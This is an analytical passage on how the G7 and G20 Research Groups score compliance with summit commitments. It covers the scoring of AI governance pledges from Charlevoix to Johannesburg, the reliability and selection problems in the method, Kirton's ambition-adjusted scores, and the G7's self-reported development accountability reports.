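| Hiroshima 2023 | +0.81 (90%) | +0.91 (96%) |
| Apulia 2024 | +0.77 (88%) | +0.83 (92%) |
| Kananaskis 2025 | +0.50 (75%) | +0.61 (80%) |

The drop of 12 percentage points since Apulia is large, but the two scores come from different sets of commitments. The leaders also made far fewer commitments at Kananaskis. *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* counts 469 for Apulia and 653 for Hiroshima, so the selectors had much longer lists to choose from in those years. The Kananaskis score looks ordinary over the longer term, as *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, puts the G7's overall compliance at 78%.

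### How G20 scoring differs

The G20 Research Group uses the same three scores and the same conversion to percentages, but it scores many more members. There are now 21, including the African Union, which joined the G20 in 2023 and which the group began to assess with the 2024 Rio de Janeiro summit. The monitoring periods are also less regular, because the G20 met twice a year at first and some of its summits since 2011 have been more than 12 months apart.

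G20 commitments are more likely to apply to only some members, such as "advanced economies" or those that use nuclear power. Analysts still start by assuming that every member should comply. They expect members outside the named group to support the others, or at least not to obstruct them.

The group used to produce its reports with a Russian partner, most recently a research centre at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration. The two teams have published separately since they began assessing the 2023 New Delhi summit.

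In the latest assessment, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, Wu and Kaur (2025) scored 13 of the summit's 174 commitments and found average compliance of +0.40, or 70%, up from 64% at the interim stage. That is close to the 71% average Kirton and Rapson calculated from 5,407 individual scores on G20 commitments from 2008 to 2018. It is unclear when the Rio monitoring period ended, because the report's title gives 5 November 2025 but two other passages give 20 August and 31 May.

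The scores varied much more between members than they did in the G7. Brazil, which hosted the summit, and the European Union each scored 92%, while the United States scored 27%. Joe Biden's government agreed to the Rio commitments in November 2024, and Donald Trump took office two months later. The method does not adjust for a change of government, so the American score mostly reflects how the Trump administration treated commitments made under Biden.

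Wu and Kaur also left the African Union out of the average for a commitment on strengthening the World Bank's finances. They marked it "n/a", probably because the bank's members are countries. The other 20 members averaged +0.25, or 63%. A score of −1 for the African Union would have lowered the result to 60%.

The G20 Research Group counted 195 commitments from the G20 leaders' summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026) dates the next summit, in Miami, to 14 and 15 December 2026, so the monitoring period for Johannesburg was still open in early December.

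## How have the G7 and G20 scored on their own AI commitments?

G7 leaders made no commitments on AI until their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. They have made about a hundred since then, and the G7 Research Group has scored eight of them. The G20 Research Group has scored at least two of the G20's AI commitments. These assessments are the closest available test of how well the scoring method works on AI commitments.

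### How many AI commitments the G7 has made

Kirton (2025) counts 127 commitments up to and including Kananaskis in *G7 AI Governance*, but this includes commitments on quantum technology. Of the 70 from Kananaskis, 47 come from the leaders' statement on AI and 21 from a separate statement on quantum technologies. The chair's summary added one on each subject. Without quantum, the total is 48 for Kananaskis and 105 for all the summits.

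| Summit | AI commitments | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | 1 |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | 1 |
| United States 2020 | 0 | – |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| Elmau 2022 | 0 | – |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | 1 |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | 1 |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 48 | 3 |
| Total | 105 | 8 |

Leaders made fewer separate promises than these numbers suggest. The Apulia communiqué mentions a planned action plan on AI at work in two places, and Kirton's list includes it twice. Four of the Kananaskis commitments concern a single blueprint to help small firms adopt AI. The list also includes sentences beginning "We recognize the need" and "We emphasize the need", although the coding manual normally excludes such wording. *G7 France* gives a higher count for Apulia, putting AI at over 85% of the summit's 33 technology commitments, which would be at least 29 rather than 25.

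The Kananaskis commitments are also clearly much more about economic benefits than the Charlevoix ones. Kirton classes 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments as dealing with risks, compared with eight of the 47 in the Kananaskis statement. The Charlevoix count is too high, since at least five of those 21 commitments mention no risk (one is to promote the use of AI by companies), but the difference remains large without them.

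*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that digital subjects made up a smaller share of commitments at Évian than at Kananaskis, but gives no figure for AI. The Évian leaders agreed, among other things, on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Monitoring of the Évian commitments began only in June 2026, so there are no final scores yet.

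### The eight scored commitments

| Summit | What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | Promote "workforce development and reskilling programs to develop the skills needed for new jobs", including for women and underrepresented groups | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | "Continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" and share research results and best practices | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | "Aim to rally all partners around our open and human centric approach" to AI | 94% |
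| Hiroshima 2023 | Have ministers "establish the Hiroshima AI process" for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | Work to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work" | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | "Sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | "Adopt AI to help build secure, resilient, and affordable energy systems and supply chains" | 88% |
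| Kananaskis 2025 | Work with emerging and developing countries "to close digital divides" | 94% |

Kirton averages the first four scores to get 92%, and concludes that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. Four scores are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The leaders had made 32 AI commitments by the end of the Hiroshima summit, and their compliance with the other 28 is unknown. If one of the two scores of 100% had been 60%, the average would have been ten points lower.

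Adding the Apulia score and the two Kananaskis scores for commitments that mention AI gives an average of 91% for seven commitments. The average is still 91% if the commitment on digital divides is included, which Kirton counts because it is in the AI statement. The Charlevoix commitment doesn't mention AI either. Even with all eight, the G7 Research Group has scored less than 8% of the G7's AI commitments. It may still score more of the old ones, as it assigned an analyst to another Charlevoix AI commitment in January 2025, more than six years after that summit. Kirton's list has no result for that commitment.

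Kirton compares his 92% for AI commitments with the G7's long-term average of 78% for all subjects. A fairer comparison is with other commitments from the same summits, because recent scores have been high on all subjects. The AI commitment scored 94% at Cornwall, where the overall average was 90%, 100% at Hiroshima, where it was 96%, and 94% at Apulia, where it was 92%. The gap was wider at Kananaskis, where the two commitments that mention AI scored 88% and the summit as a whole scored 80%. AI commitments have therefore done slightly better than others, but by much less than the 14 points in Kirton's comparison.

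*G7 France* also gives an average of 74% for all the G7's digital commitments, which would make AI look exceptional, but that figure is probably a mistake. The paper gives 72% as the lowest score for any year, 75% as the next lowest, and at least 94% for three other years. Those scores can't average 74%.

Some of the AI promises were also easy to keep. A government could meet the Biarritz commitment by continuing to explore ways of doing more, and the Cornwall one by encouraging others to support the G7's approach. The Charlevoix and Kananaskis commitments called for programmes, investment or the use of AI, and most scored lower. In van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's scores for Kananaskis, Japan received 0 for both AI in small firms and AI in energy. The United States also received 0 for small firms, and the United Kingdom for energy. So few cases can only hint that easier promises score higher,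 and the Apulia commitment is an exception. It was one of the most demanding on paper but scored 94%.

### AI at work: the Apulia assessment

G7 leaders at the Apulia summit promised to work to ensure that AI would encourage inclusion and equal opportunities in people's jobs. This outcome is hard to measure. To assess it, a researcher might study whether hiring software treats men and women alike, or which groups of workers AI has helped and harmed.

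The scoring guideline in the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) defines "ensure" as making something certain to happen, but a member could earn +1 by taking at least four "strong actions". The number four does not come from the communiqué, and the report does not explain it. The leaders' promise was about AI's effect on work in general, while the analysts looked for something slightly different, "inclusive and equal AI-based opportunities", which mostly means jobs and training in AI.

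Strong actions included funding research on how AI will change work, setting up training for marginalised groups, teaching children about AI, and regulating AI to protect workers. Attending meetings, consulting unions and making supportive statements counted as weak actions. A member received 0 for one to three strong actions or at least four weak ones, and −1 for less. It could also receive −1 for acting against the commitment, which "may include the cancellation" of strong actions and related policies, or for promoting AI at work without doing anything for inclusion.

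France scored 0 and everyone else scored +1. The United States' score is the most debatable, because power passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump during the monitoring period. The report lists 32 American actions, 28 of them from Biden's presidency and four from Trump's. Many have no obvious connection to equality at work, such as support for a South Korean company's chip factory in Indiana and a task force on AI and national security.

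Still, at least four US actions qualify as strong. The Biden administration committed $504 million to regional technology hubs, partly to create AI jobs in marginalised areas, and later added $210 million for six hubs. It also announced more than $100 million for purposes including education and careers for marginalised groups, while the National Science Foundation put $8 million into preparing a diverse AI workforce. If the two rounds of hub funding count as one action, Trump's April 2025 order on AI education and apprenticeships would be the fourth. The United States would have earned a +1 if the guideline had required only four strong actions.

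However, the report records that the Trump administration repealed Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which had been the centrepiece of federal AI policy. According to the entry, the repeal "inhibits the federal government's ability to govern and enforce AI regulations". In April 2025, the White House then rescinded M-24-10, a memorandum on managing AI risks in federal agencies.

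The analysts still gave the United States +1. They acknowledged that it had begun to repeal some of its earlier measures, but noted that others remained in force. They judged that the deregulation did not reverse inclusive AI policies or directly undermine equal opportunities at work, and that it did not outweigh the wider American efforts on education, apprenticeships and inclusion. Their examples of deregulation were M-24-10 and the Department of Energy's support for AI infrastructure. They did not mention the executive order in this part of the assessment.

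This omission is serious because Biden's order had sections on supporting workers and on equity and civil rights, so its repeal comes much closer to reversing an inclusive AI policy than either example the analysts discussed. The guideline lists regulation that protects workers as a strong action. The analysts also weighed the good actions against the bad, but under the guideline as written, a member that acts against the commitment receives −1, however many strong actions it has taken.

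The analysts had some grounds for giving the United States +1. The word "may" let them decide that a particular cancellation was not serious enough to count. Repealing the order did not in itself cancel the grants to the technology hubs, and they read Trump's education order as strongly focused on inclusion. A score of 0 would probably describe the year best, but the guideline offers no clear way to give 0 to a country with four strong actions. Such a country gets +1 if the repeal did not contradict the commitment and −1 if it did. The G7's score would have fallen from 94% to 81% with −1 for the United States, and to 88% with 0.

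The count of four is also difficult to check for other members. The conclusion on the United Kingdom, for example, refers to "strong actions" without identifying them. The British list includes a scheme for testing AI medical devices and a defence project that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, neither of which is mainly about work.

In the same part of the communiqué, the leaders also said they would launch an action plan on AI in the world of work. The plan evidently exists, since the leaders at Kananaskis later promised to advance "the 2024 G7 Action Plan". The G7 Research Group could have scored the promise to launch the plan instead. That would have required much less interpretation, but it would have revealed less about what each government did for workers.

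### The Hiroshima process: a task with a date

The scored commitment from Hiroshima was of this more checkable kind. In May 2023 the leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of discussions on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), by the end of the year. Ministers were to do this through a G7 working group, in cooperation with two international bodies. An analyst could check most of this by seeing whether the process existed by 31 December.

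The G7 met this commitment. On 30 October 2023, its leaders issued a statement on the process and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, and asked ministers for a further work plan by the end of the year. All of this happened within the G7 Research Group's monitoring period, from 22 May 2023 to 15 May 2024. The score of 100% is easy to accept, and nobody had to decide how many actions were enough.

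The process was a joint achievement, though, so the score shows very little about any one government. It also doesn't show whether the process was useful. Rapson (2024), in *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, calls the process the first successful international framework for governing advanced AI, but finds its binding language fairly weak. The process committed no money to safety research, and it recommended security controls without specifying them.

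The Kananaskis leaders made at least two similar promises that the G7 Research Group did not score. They asked for a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, and Kirton notes that energy ministers produced one at their meeting on 30 and 31 October. They also promised the blueprint for small firms, which digital ministers presented in Montréal on 9 December (G7 2025). The G7 seems good at delivering AI documents on time, but a government can help write such a document without changing anything at home.

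### The G20's 73% and 100%

The G20 Research Group scored compliance with an AI commitment from the 2021 Rome summit at 73% and with one from the 2023 New Delhi summit at 100%. The two scoring guidelines were too different for these scores to show that compliance improved.

At the 2021 Rome summit, G20 leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles", which are non-binding and date from 2019, while considering the needs of small firms and start-ups. Alexander Ignatov, of the G20 Research Group's Russian partner, led the assessment. The scoring guideline in *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) required strong action in all five of the Principles' policy areas: research, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation. Some of that action had to be aimed at small firms or start-ups. Declarations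 and participation in talks did not count as strong action, and governments had to back their plans with money, laws or institutions.

Ten members scored +1, nine scored 0 and South Africa scored −1. Some of the evidence fit the scoring guideline only loosely. For example, Argentina scored +1, but several of the actions listed for it were general grants for innovation and the knowledge economy, with no stated connection to AI.

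At the 2023 New Delhi summit, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members +1. Under the scoring guideline, verbal affirmation counted as evidence of cooperation, and a single action could satisfy both halves of the promise if it was about international rules. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) had given Argentina and Mexico 0, for an average of 95% across all members.

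The final report's evidence for Argentina's compliance included a United Nations resolution on AI that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. If joining a consensus counts, it is hard to see how any G20 country could have failed. A government could presumably also have earned credit by attending the Bletchley or Seoul AI summits, both held during the monitoring period. The analysts were not necessarily too generous, since the leaders had promised little more than to cooperate and keep talking. But a score of 100% for that promise does not show that members regulated AI or made it safer.

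The digital commitment that the G20 Research Group scored from the 2024 Rio summit was about online platform transparency, so its 79% compliance score is not an AI result.

At Johannesburg in November 2025, G20 leaders made 195 commitments, five of them on AI. Kirton describes most of the five as unambitious and focused on Africa, but does not list them. The G20 (2025) declaration has four clear candidates. Members reaffirmed the AI Principles, said they would promote international cooperation, and encouraged both access to computing power in African countries and the growth of an African AI industry through voluntary contributions. The fifth may be a sentence listing subjects, such as human rights and safety, that "must be addressed".

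The Johannesburg promise on cooperation is almost the same as the New Delhi one, but it omits the words "on international governance for AI". Those words made the difference between +1 and 0 under the New Delhi guideline, so analysts would have to write a new rule. They would also have to decide how to treat the United States, which boycotted the summit. Kirton (2025), in *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit*, expects low compliance with the Johannesburg commitments as a whole, partly because very few of them require anyone to monitor or report on progress.

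## How far can compliance scores be trusted?

Volunteers, many of them students, score each commitment using a guideline that is usually written just for that commitment. Another team using the same press releases might score a government differently, and nobody seems to know how often that would happen.

### Would two analysts give the same score?

Researchers who grade documents by hand normally check whether graders agree by having two people grade the same material separately. The G7 and G20 Research Groups do not seem to have published such a test. Colleagues review the guidelines and editors check the drafts, which catches mistakes but doesn't measure how much graders disagree.

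The percentage of matching scores would not show how reliable the scoring is either, because most scores are the same. At Kananaskis, 66% of the individual scores were +1, 28% were 0 and 6% were −1. Two analysts who assigned scores at random in those proportions would still agree about 52% of the time (0.66² + 0.28² + 0.06²). Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two analysts agreed on 80% of the scores, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

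Some disagreement over scores is likely. The Global Governance Program calls the scoring guidelines "the most controversial and the most important part" of its instructions to analysts and accepts that no single standard can always apply to every country, because governments can keep the same promise in different ways. Larionova and Shelepov (2017), from the Russian institute that used to score the G20 with Toronto, are more confident, writing that the method "ensures consistency across members, commitments and presidencies". A shared scale and manual must help, but in the Apulia AI assessment the written guideline and the analysts' reasoning supported different scores for the United States.

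The Russian partner's scores offer little independent check, because the two teams produced one set of scores together for most of the G20's history. *G20 and BRICS Compliance by Issue Area* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) gives +0.59 for compliance on trade after the 2008 Washington summit. *Comparison of G20 Compliance Scores, 2008–2012* (Bracht, 2013) gives the same score for that summit, from a joint report that covered a single trade commitment, so the two are almost certainly the same figure. Popova, also on the Russian side, gives 77.6% for the 2018 summit, which probably comes from the joint project too.

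The Russian team, then based at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, carried out a separate exercise in 2012. *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation* (Larionova, 2012) used the same three scores for seven subjects, but counted everything governments had done between the adoption of a decision and the end of October 2012. Governments therefore had much longer to keep the older promises than they would in a Toronto report, so the results are not comparable. If the teams have scored any of the same commitments since they separated, comparing those scores would be the first real test of the method, but no such comparison seems to have been published.

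The best defence of the scores is that the evidence is public. The final Kananaskis report runs to 671 pages, so a sceptical reader can look up what a government did and score it again. The groups also correct their scores. The G20 Research Group published its report on the 2020 Riyadh summit in October 2021, then changed some scores after receiving new information, as the revised *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021) records.

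Corrections may bias scores upward, though, because a government with a 0 has a reason to send in more evidence, but one with a +1 has no reason to point out that it did too little. Of the 160 Kananaskis scores, 19 rose and one fell between the interim and final reports. Much of the increase must come from action governments took in the second half of the year, but the tables do not separate that from earlier action that analysts had missed.

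### What 20 commitments can represent

The G7 Research Group scored 20 of the 148 Kananaskis commitments (14%), and the average score was 80%. Even if it had drawn those 20 at random, the variation in their scores would imply a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the average for all 148 could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. That range includes the G7's long-term average of 78%, so the scores would not be enough to tell whether compliance with the Kananaskis commitments was better or worse than usual.

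Even that margin does not apply, because the group chose the commitments deliberately, which could have raised or lowered the average by an unknown amount. The Global Governance Program concedes that a selected commitment is not always the most important one on its subject and does not necessarily represent that subject. The 20 scores can support a cautious statement about the summit, but not one about the G7's record on AI, where three commitments are used to represent 47.

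Bracht provides the best available evidence of how much selection matters. The joint reports on the G20 covered 70 commitments from the first seven summits. Toronto researchers and students later scored more, bringing the total to 107. The average across summits fell only from 73% to 71%, which gives some support to the original selections.

Scores for individual summits changed more. Pittsburgh and Toronto each rose by about four points, while the 2010 Seoul summit fell from 75%, based on 13 commitments, to 69%, based on 35. The 22 added commitments must therefore have averaged about 65%, ten points below the first 13. Most of them were about development, then a new subject for the G20. They also came from studies that had no outside feedback, so missing evidence could explain part of the gap.

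A random sample would remove the bias, but it might leave out the commitments readers most want to know about. The group could instead choose ten commitments and draw another ten at random. If the two sets had similar average scores, the group's selection would be much easier to trust.

### When activity counts as success

At Kananaskis, the leaders committed to "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature". All eight members received +1, so the score was 100%. The promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets received 31%, although the G7 published the roadmap within five months.

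It is hard to see how a rich country could have failed the first promise, on biodiversity, since all rich countries have conservation programmes and the text sets no amount, area or date. The minerals promise was far more detailed, and each detail added a requirement that analysts could find unmet. A drafter who wanted a good score would therefore write more promises like the one on biodiversity.

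Vague wording doesn't guarantee a high score. The leaders also promised to "support countries facing debt challenges", which is about as vague, and scored 56%. A promise to "foster a common understanding" of transnational repression got the same score, with −1 for France, Germany and Italy. Analysts evidently mark governments down when they find little activity, but if the text contains no standard, they can't say whether the activity was enough.

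The Global Governance Program responds that it scores governments on what they promised, not on what others think the problem requires. This is reasonable, since compliance and effectiveness are different. The program also warns that very precise promises with short deadlines can lead governments to do exactly what the text requires and neglect the underlying problem.

A strict reading can also produce odd results in the other direction. HSE's *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation talking points* (2012) gives the example of Russia and the G20's promise at the 2010 Toronto summit to reduce government debt as a share of GDP. Forecasters expected Russia's debt to fall to 9.9% of GDP in 2013 and then rise to 12.9% by 2017. Under the wording of the promise, Russia would have complied only partially, although its debt was among the lowest in the G20 and would remain so.

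### High compliance with shallow promises

Even if the analysts were perfectly reliable and scored every commitment, a high score could mean that governments had promised very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They focused on the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it.

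If governments mostly choose to sign agreements that require little change, they will mostly comply, and nobody will have to punish them. A country whose emissions are already falling by 2% a year can keep a promise of a 2% cut by doing nothing new. Keeping a promise to cut emissions by 6% costs money, and each government would be better off letting the others make the effort. Governments gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so stronger penalties are needed to stop them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concluded that good compliance with shallow agreements is no evidence that deep ones would work without enforcement.

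They were arguing against what they called the managerial school, whose best-known statement is Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes's *On Compliance* (1993). According to Kirton and Cormier's *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (2015), this school expects states to comply because they have no reason to agree to things that are against their interests. When states don't comply, the school usually attributes it to unclear wording or a lack of money, administrative capacity or legal authority. Its remedies are clearer promises, more openness about who has done what, and demands that increase in steps.

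Someone who takes the managerial view can reply that a promise is not empty just because it suits the government that made it. Governments often fail to do things they want to do, and a public promise can help a ministry get its budget. Negotiations may also change what a government wants, and then its earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the negotiations. These are good reasons not to dismiss every promise that governments keep, but neither they nor the scores show which of the +1s at Kananaskis reflect a change of behaviour.

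Kirton and Cormier accept that G7 scores support "only a weak causal claim". The economist Kirchner (2016) goes further about the G20, arguing that many of its initiatives on economic policy and financial regulation would have happened without the leaders' summits. He argues from particular cases, and his article appeared in the *Cato Journal*, which is published by a libertarian think tank generally sceptical of regulation, but nothing in the compliance scores would refute his argument.

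Later researchers tried to separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it. Jana von Stein, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), studied countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. These countries restricted payments less than others, but once she accounted for the conditions that had led them to accept the rule, she found that the legal commitment itself had little effect. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect.

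That dispute was about a single legal rule, with decades of data on many signatories and non-signatories. A G7 researcher has a harder task, because the members normally make each commitment together, leaving no similar non-signatory for comparison. The AI summits may allow slightly better comparisons, since the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement.

### The ambition-adjusted score

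The ambition-adjusted score that Kirton added to the Global Governance Program's manual is a partial remedy. He halved the compliance scores of the eight Kananaskis commitments he had coded as low in ambition, then averaged them with the other 12. On the interim results, this lowered the summit's score from 75% to 61%.

Kirton reports that members' compliance was 78% for the ambitious commitments and only 35% for the others. He calls this perhaps paradoxical, since one would expect easier promises to score higher. But the 35% is the figure after halving. The 75% average for all 20 commitments is made up of 60% from one group and 40% from the other, so the original score for the low-ambition group must satisfy:

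0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × *x* = 75

This gives *x* = 70.5, and half of that is about 35. The gap between the groups before the penalty was therefore about eight points, not 43.

The individual scores confirm this. Under Kirton's rules, eight promises have low-ambition verbs: those on peace in the Middle East, pressure on Russia, AI for small firms, minerals projects, debt, the targets of transnational repression, the minerals roadmap and infrastructure. In van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's interim tables, they average 71% and the other 12 average 78%, as Kirton reported.

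The small gap that remains depends heavily on the roadmap, which has by far the lowest score of the 20 and would have counted as high under Kirton's 2020 list of verbs. Moving this one commitment to the other group reverses the order in the interim results and removes the gap in the final ones:

| Kananaskis results | High ambition | Low ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, as Kirton reports them | 78% | 35% |
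| Interim, without halving | 78% | 71% |
| Interim, without halving, roadmap counted as high | 74% | 78% |
| Final, without halving | 84% | 74% |
| Final, without halving, roadmap counted as high | 80% | 80% |

Kirton's second piece of evidence comes from the 1996 Lyon summit, where the G7 averaged 78% on 12 ambitious commitments and 60% on nine others. He can't have halved the 60%, because the original would have been 120%, so the gap is real. But it comes from 21 commitments at a single summit.

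Even if ambitious promises did score higher, that would not count against Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because verbs are a poor measure of depth. "Taking actions" is one of Kirton's high-ambition phrases, so the biodiversity promise counts as ambitious and the minerals roadmap does not. To measure depth, a researcher would need to know what each government had already planned to do before the summit, which the wording of the promise does not show.

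The penalty is also arbitrary. Kirton gives no reason for taking off half rather than a quarter, and a summit that made only modest promises could never score above 50%, even if every member kept all of them. The adjustment is still useful as a warning that keeping 75% of easy promises is a different achievement from keeping 75% of hard ones. Publishing the two unadjusted averages side by side would be safer.

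Kirton's comparison over time has a separate flaw. He finds that 93% of commitments were ambitious in 1975, 51% in 1996 and 60% in 2025. The first two figures cover every commitment from those summits, but the third covers only the 20 that the G7 Research Group selected, under rules that favour ambitious commitments.

### What statistical studies have found

Few people outside the Toronto network have studied G7 or G20 compliance statistically. Von Furstenberg and Daniels were the first. Daniels tested whether the 209 economic promises they scored had any credibility and, according to Kirton and Cormier, found that they had a little. The scores showed no trend from 1975 to 1989 but varied widely by subject, from 0.73 for trade to −0.70 for exchange rates, where governments on average moved away from what they had promised.

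Quan Li used the same period to test whether governments break promises when others do. Kirton and Cormier report that he found this pattern only for promises on inflation. The economist Mina Baliamoune also found low compliance, and found that economies did not necessarily do better when governments had complied. Marcel Fratzscher (2009) studied exchange rates instead of compliance scores. He examined 76 G7 communiqués since 1975 and found that the main currencies tended to move in the direction the G7 wanted. However, he suggested that ministers had been good at spotting currencies that were out of line, and that their statements had not caused the correction.

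These outside studies report lower compliance than Toronto's, but part of the difference comes from arithmetic. Von Furstenberg and Daniels's average of about 0.31 was a share of the promised change, but Kirton and Cormier convert it as if it were a three-point score and get 66%. They then describe compliance as rising from +0.31 to +0.43 and then +0.51 over three periods. The middle figure comes from Kokotsis's study of two countries and a few subjects, and the last from the G7 Research Group's selected commitments. Kirton and Cormier acknowledge that the methods differ "slightly", but that understates the difference. The three figures measure different things, so they can't establish a trend.

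Most of the statistical work comes from Toronto itself. Kirton and Cormier analysed 425 scored commitments and found that when the United States complied with one, other members were 31 percentage points more likely to comply as well. The figure was 40 points for Canada and the United Kingdom. They conclude that the G7 is a club of equals whose members respond to one another. A simpler explanation is that some commitments are easier than others and analysts apply the same guideline to every member. An easy commitment or a generous guideline would raise every member's score even if governments paid no attention to one another.

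They also tested four explanations for compliance, including hosting the summit, which raised the probability of complying by five points. None explained much by itself. They found that holding meetings of G7 ministers was associated with higher compliance when the G7 also had a formal system of accountability. The difference was two or three points across all subjects and 25 points for sustainable development, but the larger result was significant only at the 10% level. It could easily be due to chance, because they ran several tests on the same data.

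The studies of compliance catalysts have a similar weakness. Researchers in the group have identified more than 20 such features of wording, but Kirton and Cormier describe regressions on as few as 30 commitments on health, 39 on climate and 42 on finance and development. With so many features and so few cases, some will appear to matter by chance. A one-year timetable seemed to help in more than one health study, but those studies shared most of their data.

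Kirton and Rapson used a much larger set of 5,407 scores to test eight possible influences on G20 compliance. But those scores cover 277 commitments, and each commitment has the same wording for every member who made it, so the sample for questions about wording is closer to 277 than to 5,407. Outsiders can rerun some of the G7 work because the G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Summit Compliance Data Sets by Issue, 1985-2013* (2015) gives each member's scores on the 425 commitments. They would have to regrade the evidence to find out whether those scores are right.

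## What do governments' own accountability reports add?

Outside analysts mostly work from press releases, announcements and news stories. A ministry also knows how much money it has paid out, which projects it counted toward a promise and why any are late. Since 2010 the G7 governments have used such information to report on their own promises, but only those on international development.

### From L'Aquila to a three-year cycle

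The group, known as the G8 while Russia belonged to it, had already tried self-reporting on a small scale. In *The Muskoka Accountability Report*, Kokotsis mentions a review of the group's anti-corruption promises and a preliminary report in 2009 on food, water, health and education. At their 2009 summit in L'Aquila, Italy, the leaders promised "a full and comprehensive accountability mechanism by 2010". They gave the job to senior officials, who formed the Accountability Working Group.

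The G7's *Elmau Progress Report 2022* explains that the governments chose to report on themselves because their declarations are not legally binding and the G7 has no secretariat that anyone could hold responsible. Both points are also true of the AI summits. Kokotsis suggests that the G8 also wanted to show that it was still useful, because the G20 was becoming the main forum for economic cooperation.

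The officials published their first full report five days before the 2010 summit in Muskoka, Canada. The 88-page report covered 56 commitments in nine subject areas. For each area, it set out what the leaders had promised, what they had done and what had resulted. According to the development news organisation Devex, the G8 reported that it was about four-fifths of the way to its goal of raising aid by $50 billion a year by 2010. But Bracht (2010) notes in *Taking Stock of Accountability at the 2010 G8 Muskoka Summit* that most of the aid figures were from 2008.

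Kokotsis, who was director of accountability at the Toronto research groups, welcomed the report but listed seven faults. It had no common baselines and no scores for comparing countries, and its entries on Canada and the United States were much fuller than those on Italy and Russia. It may have counted some money twice, once as a country's own aid and again as a donation to an international organisation. She also listed the criteria officials used to choose the 56 commitments, such as whether a promise was measurable and within the G8's control, but said the report did not explain them.

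Comprehensive reports have followed every three years, in 2013, 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2025. In the years between, the working group publishes narrower reports, such as those on health in 2011 and food security in 2012.

The 2013 edition, the G8's *Lough Erne Accountability Report*, added five grades for progress: excellent, good, satisfactory, below expectations and off track. The governments rated their progress as good or satisfactory in all nine subject areas, but gave some individual promises lower grades. For example, they rated progress on cutting the cost of sending money home from abroad as "below expectations".

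The British government, which chaired the G8 that year, asked outside organisations to comment on the report. Its *Lough Erne Accountability Report comments by key stakeholder organisations* includes a response from the Overseas Development Institute, a think tank. The charity WaterAid complained in Devex's *A good start, but G8 must try harder on accountability* that the report graded "the whole class" and hid how each country had done. That was true of most commitments, because the G8 graded countries separately only where leaders had clearly meant each country to make its own promise, as they had on aid levels.

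### The 2025 report

The G7's sixth and latest comprehensive report (G7, 2025) covers 43 commitments in 11 subject areas, including health, education, migration and humanitarian assistance. The working group sets a baseline, indicators and data sources for each commitment. It separates effectiveness from compliance by using contextual indicators to describe conditions in the world, such as education outcomes in a region, and output indicators to measure what the G7 did, such as funding a project or changing a regulation.

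Much of the data comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics, and the rest comes from government departments. For aid, the working group counts money that governments have paid out, which is a stricter test than counting announcements.

The 2025 method does not include grades, so readers have to judge compliance themselves, and the figures sometimes conflict. In 2015, G7 leaders promised to "reverse the declining trend" of aid to the least developed countries. Between 2019 and 2023, G7 aid to those countries rose from $32.5 billion to $42.3 billion, before adjusting for inflation, but fell from 30% to 25% of all G7 aid. Whether the G7 kept its promise depends on whether the promise was about the amount of aid or the share.

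The United States did not endorse the report or help to draft it, although it was the largest donor and gave 38% of the G7 countries' aid in 2023. The report's US figures come entirely from public sources.

### Following one pledge: $600 billion for infrastructure

At the 2022 summit in Elmau, Germany, G7 leaders said they would aim to mobilise "up to USD 600 billion" over five years for infrastructure in developing countries, under a scheme called the Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment. "Mobilise" covers both public money and private investment that governments help to attract. The pledge has an amount and a deadline, but because it says "up to", any smaller sum would also fit the wording.

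By October 2025, the G7 put the total at over $410 billion, or 68% of the target. Forty of the 60 months (67%) had passed, so the G7 was almost exactly on schedule, assuming equal progress each year.

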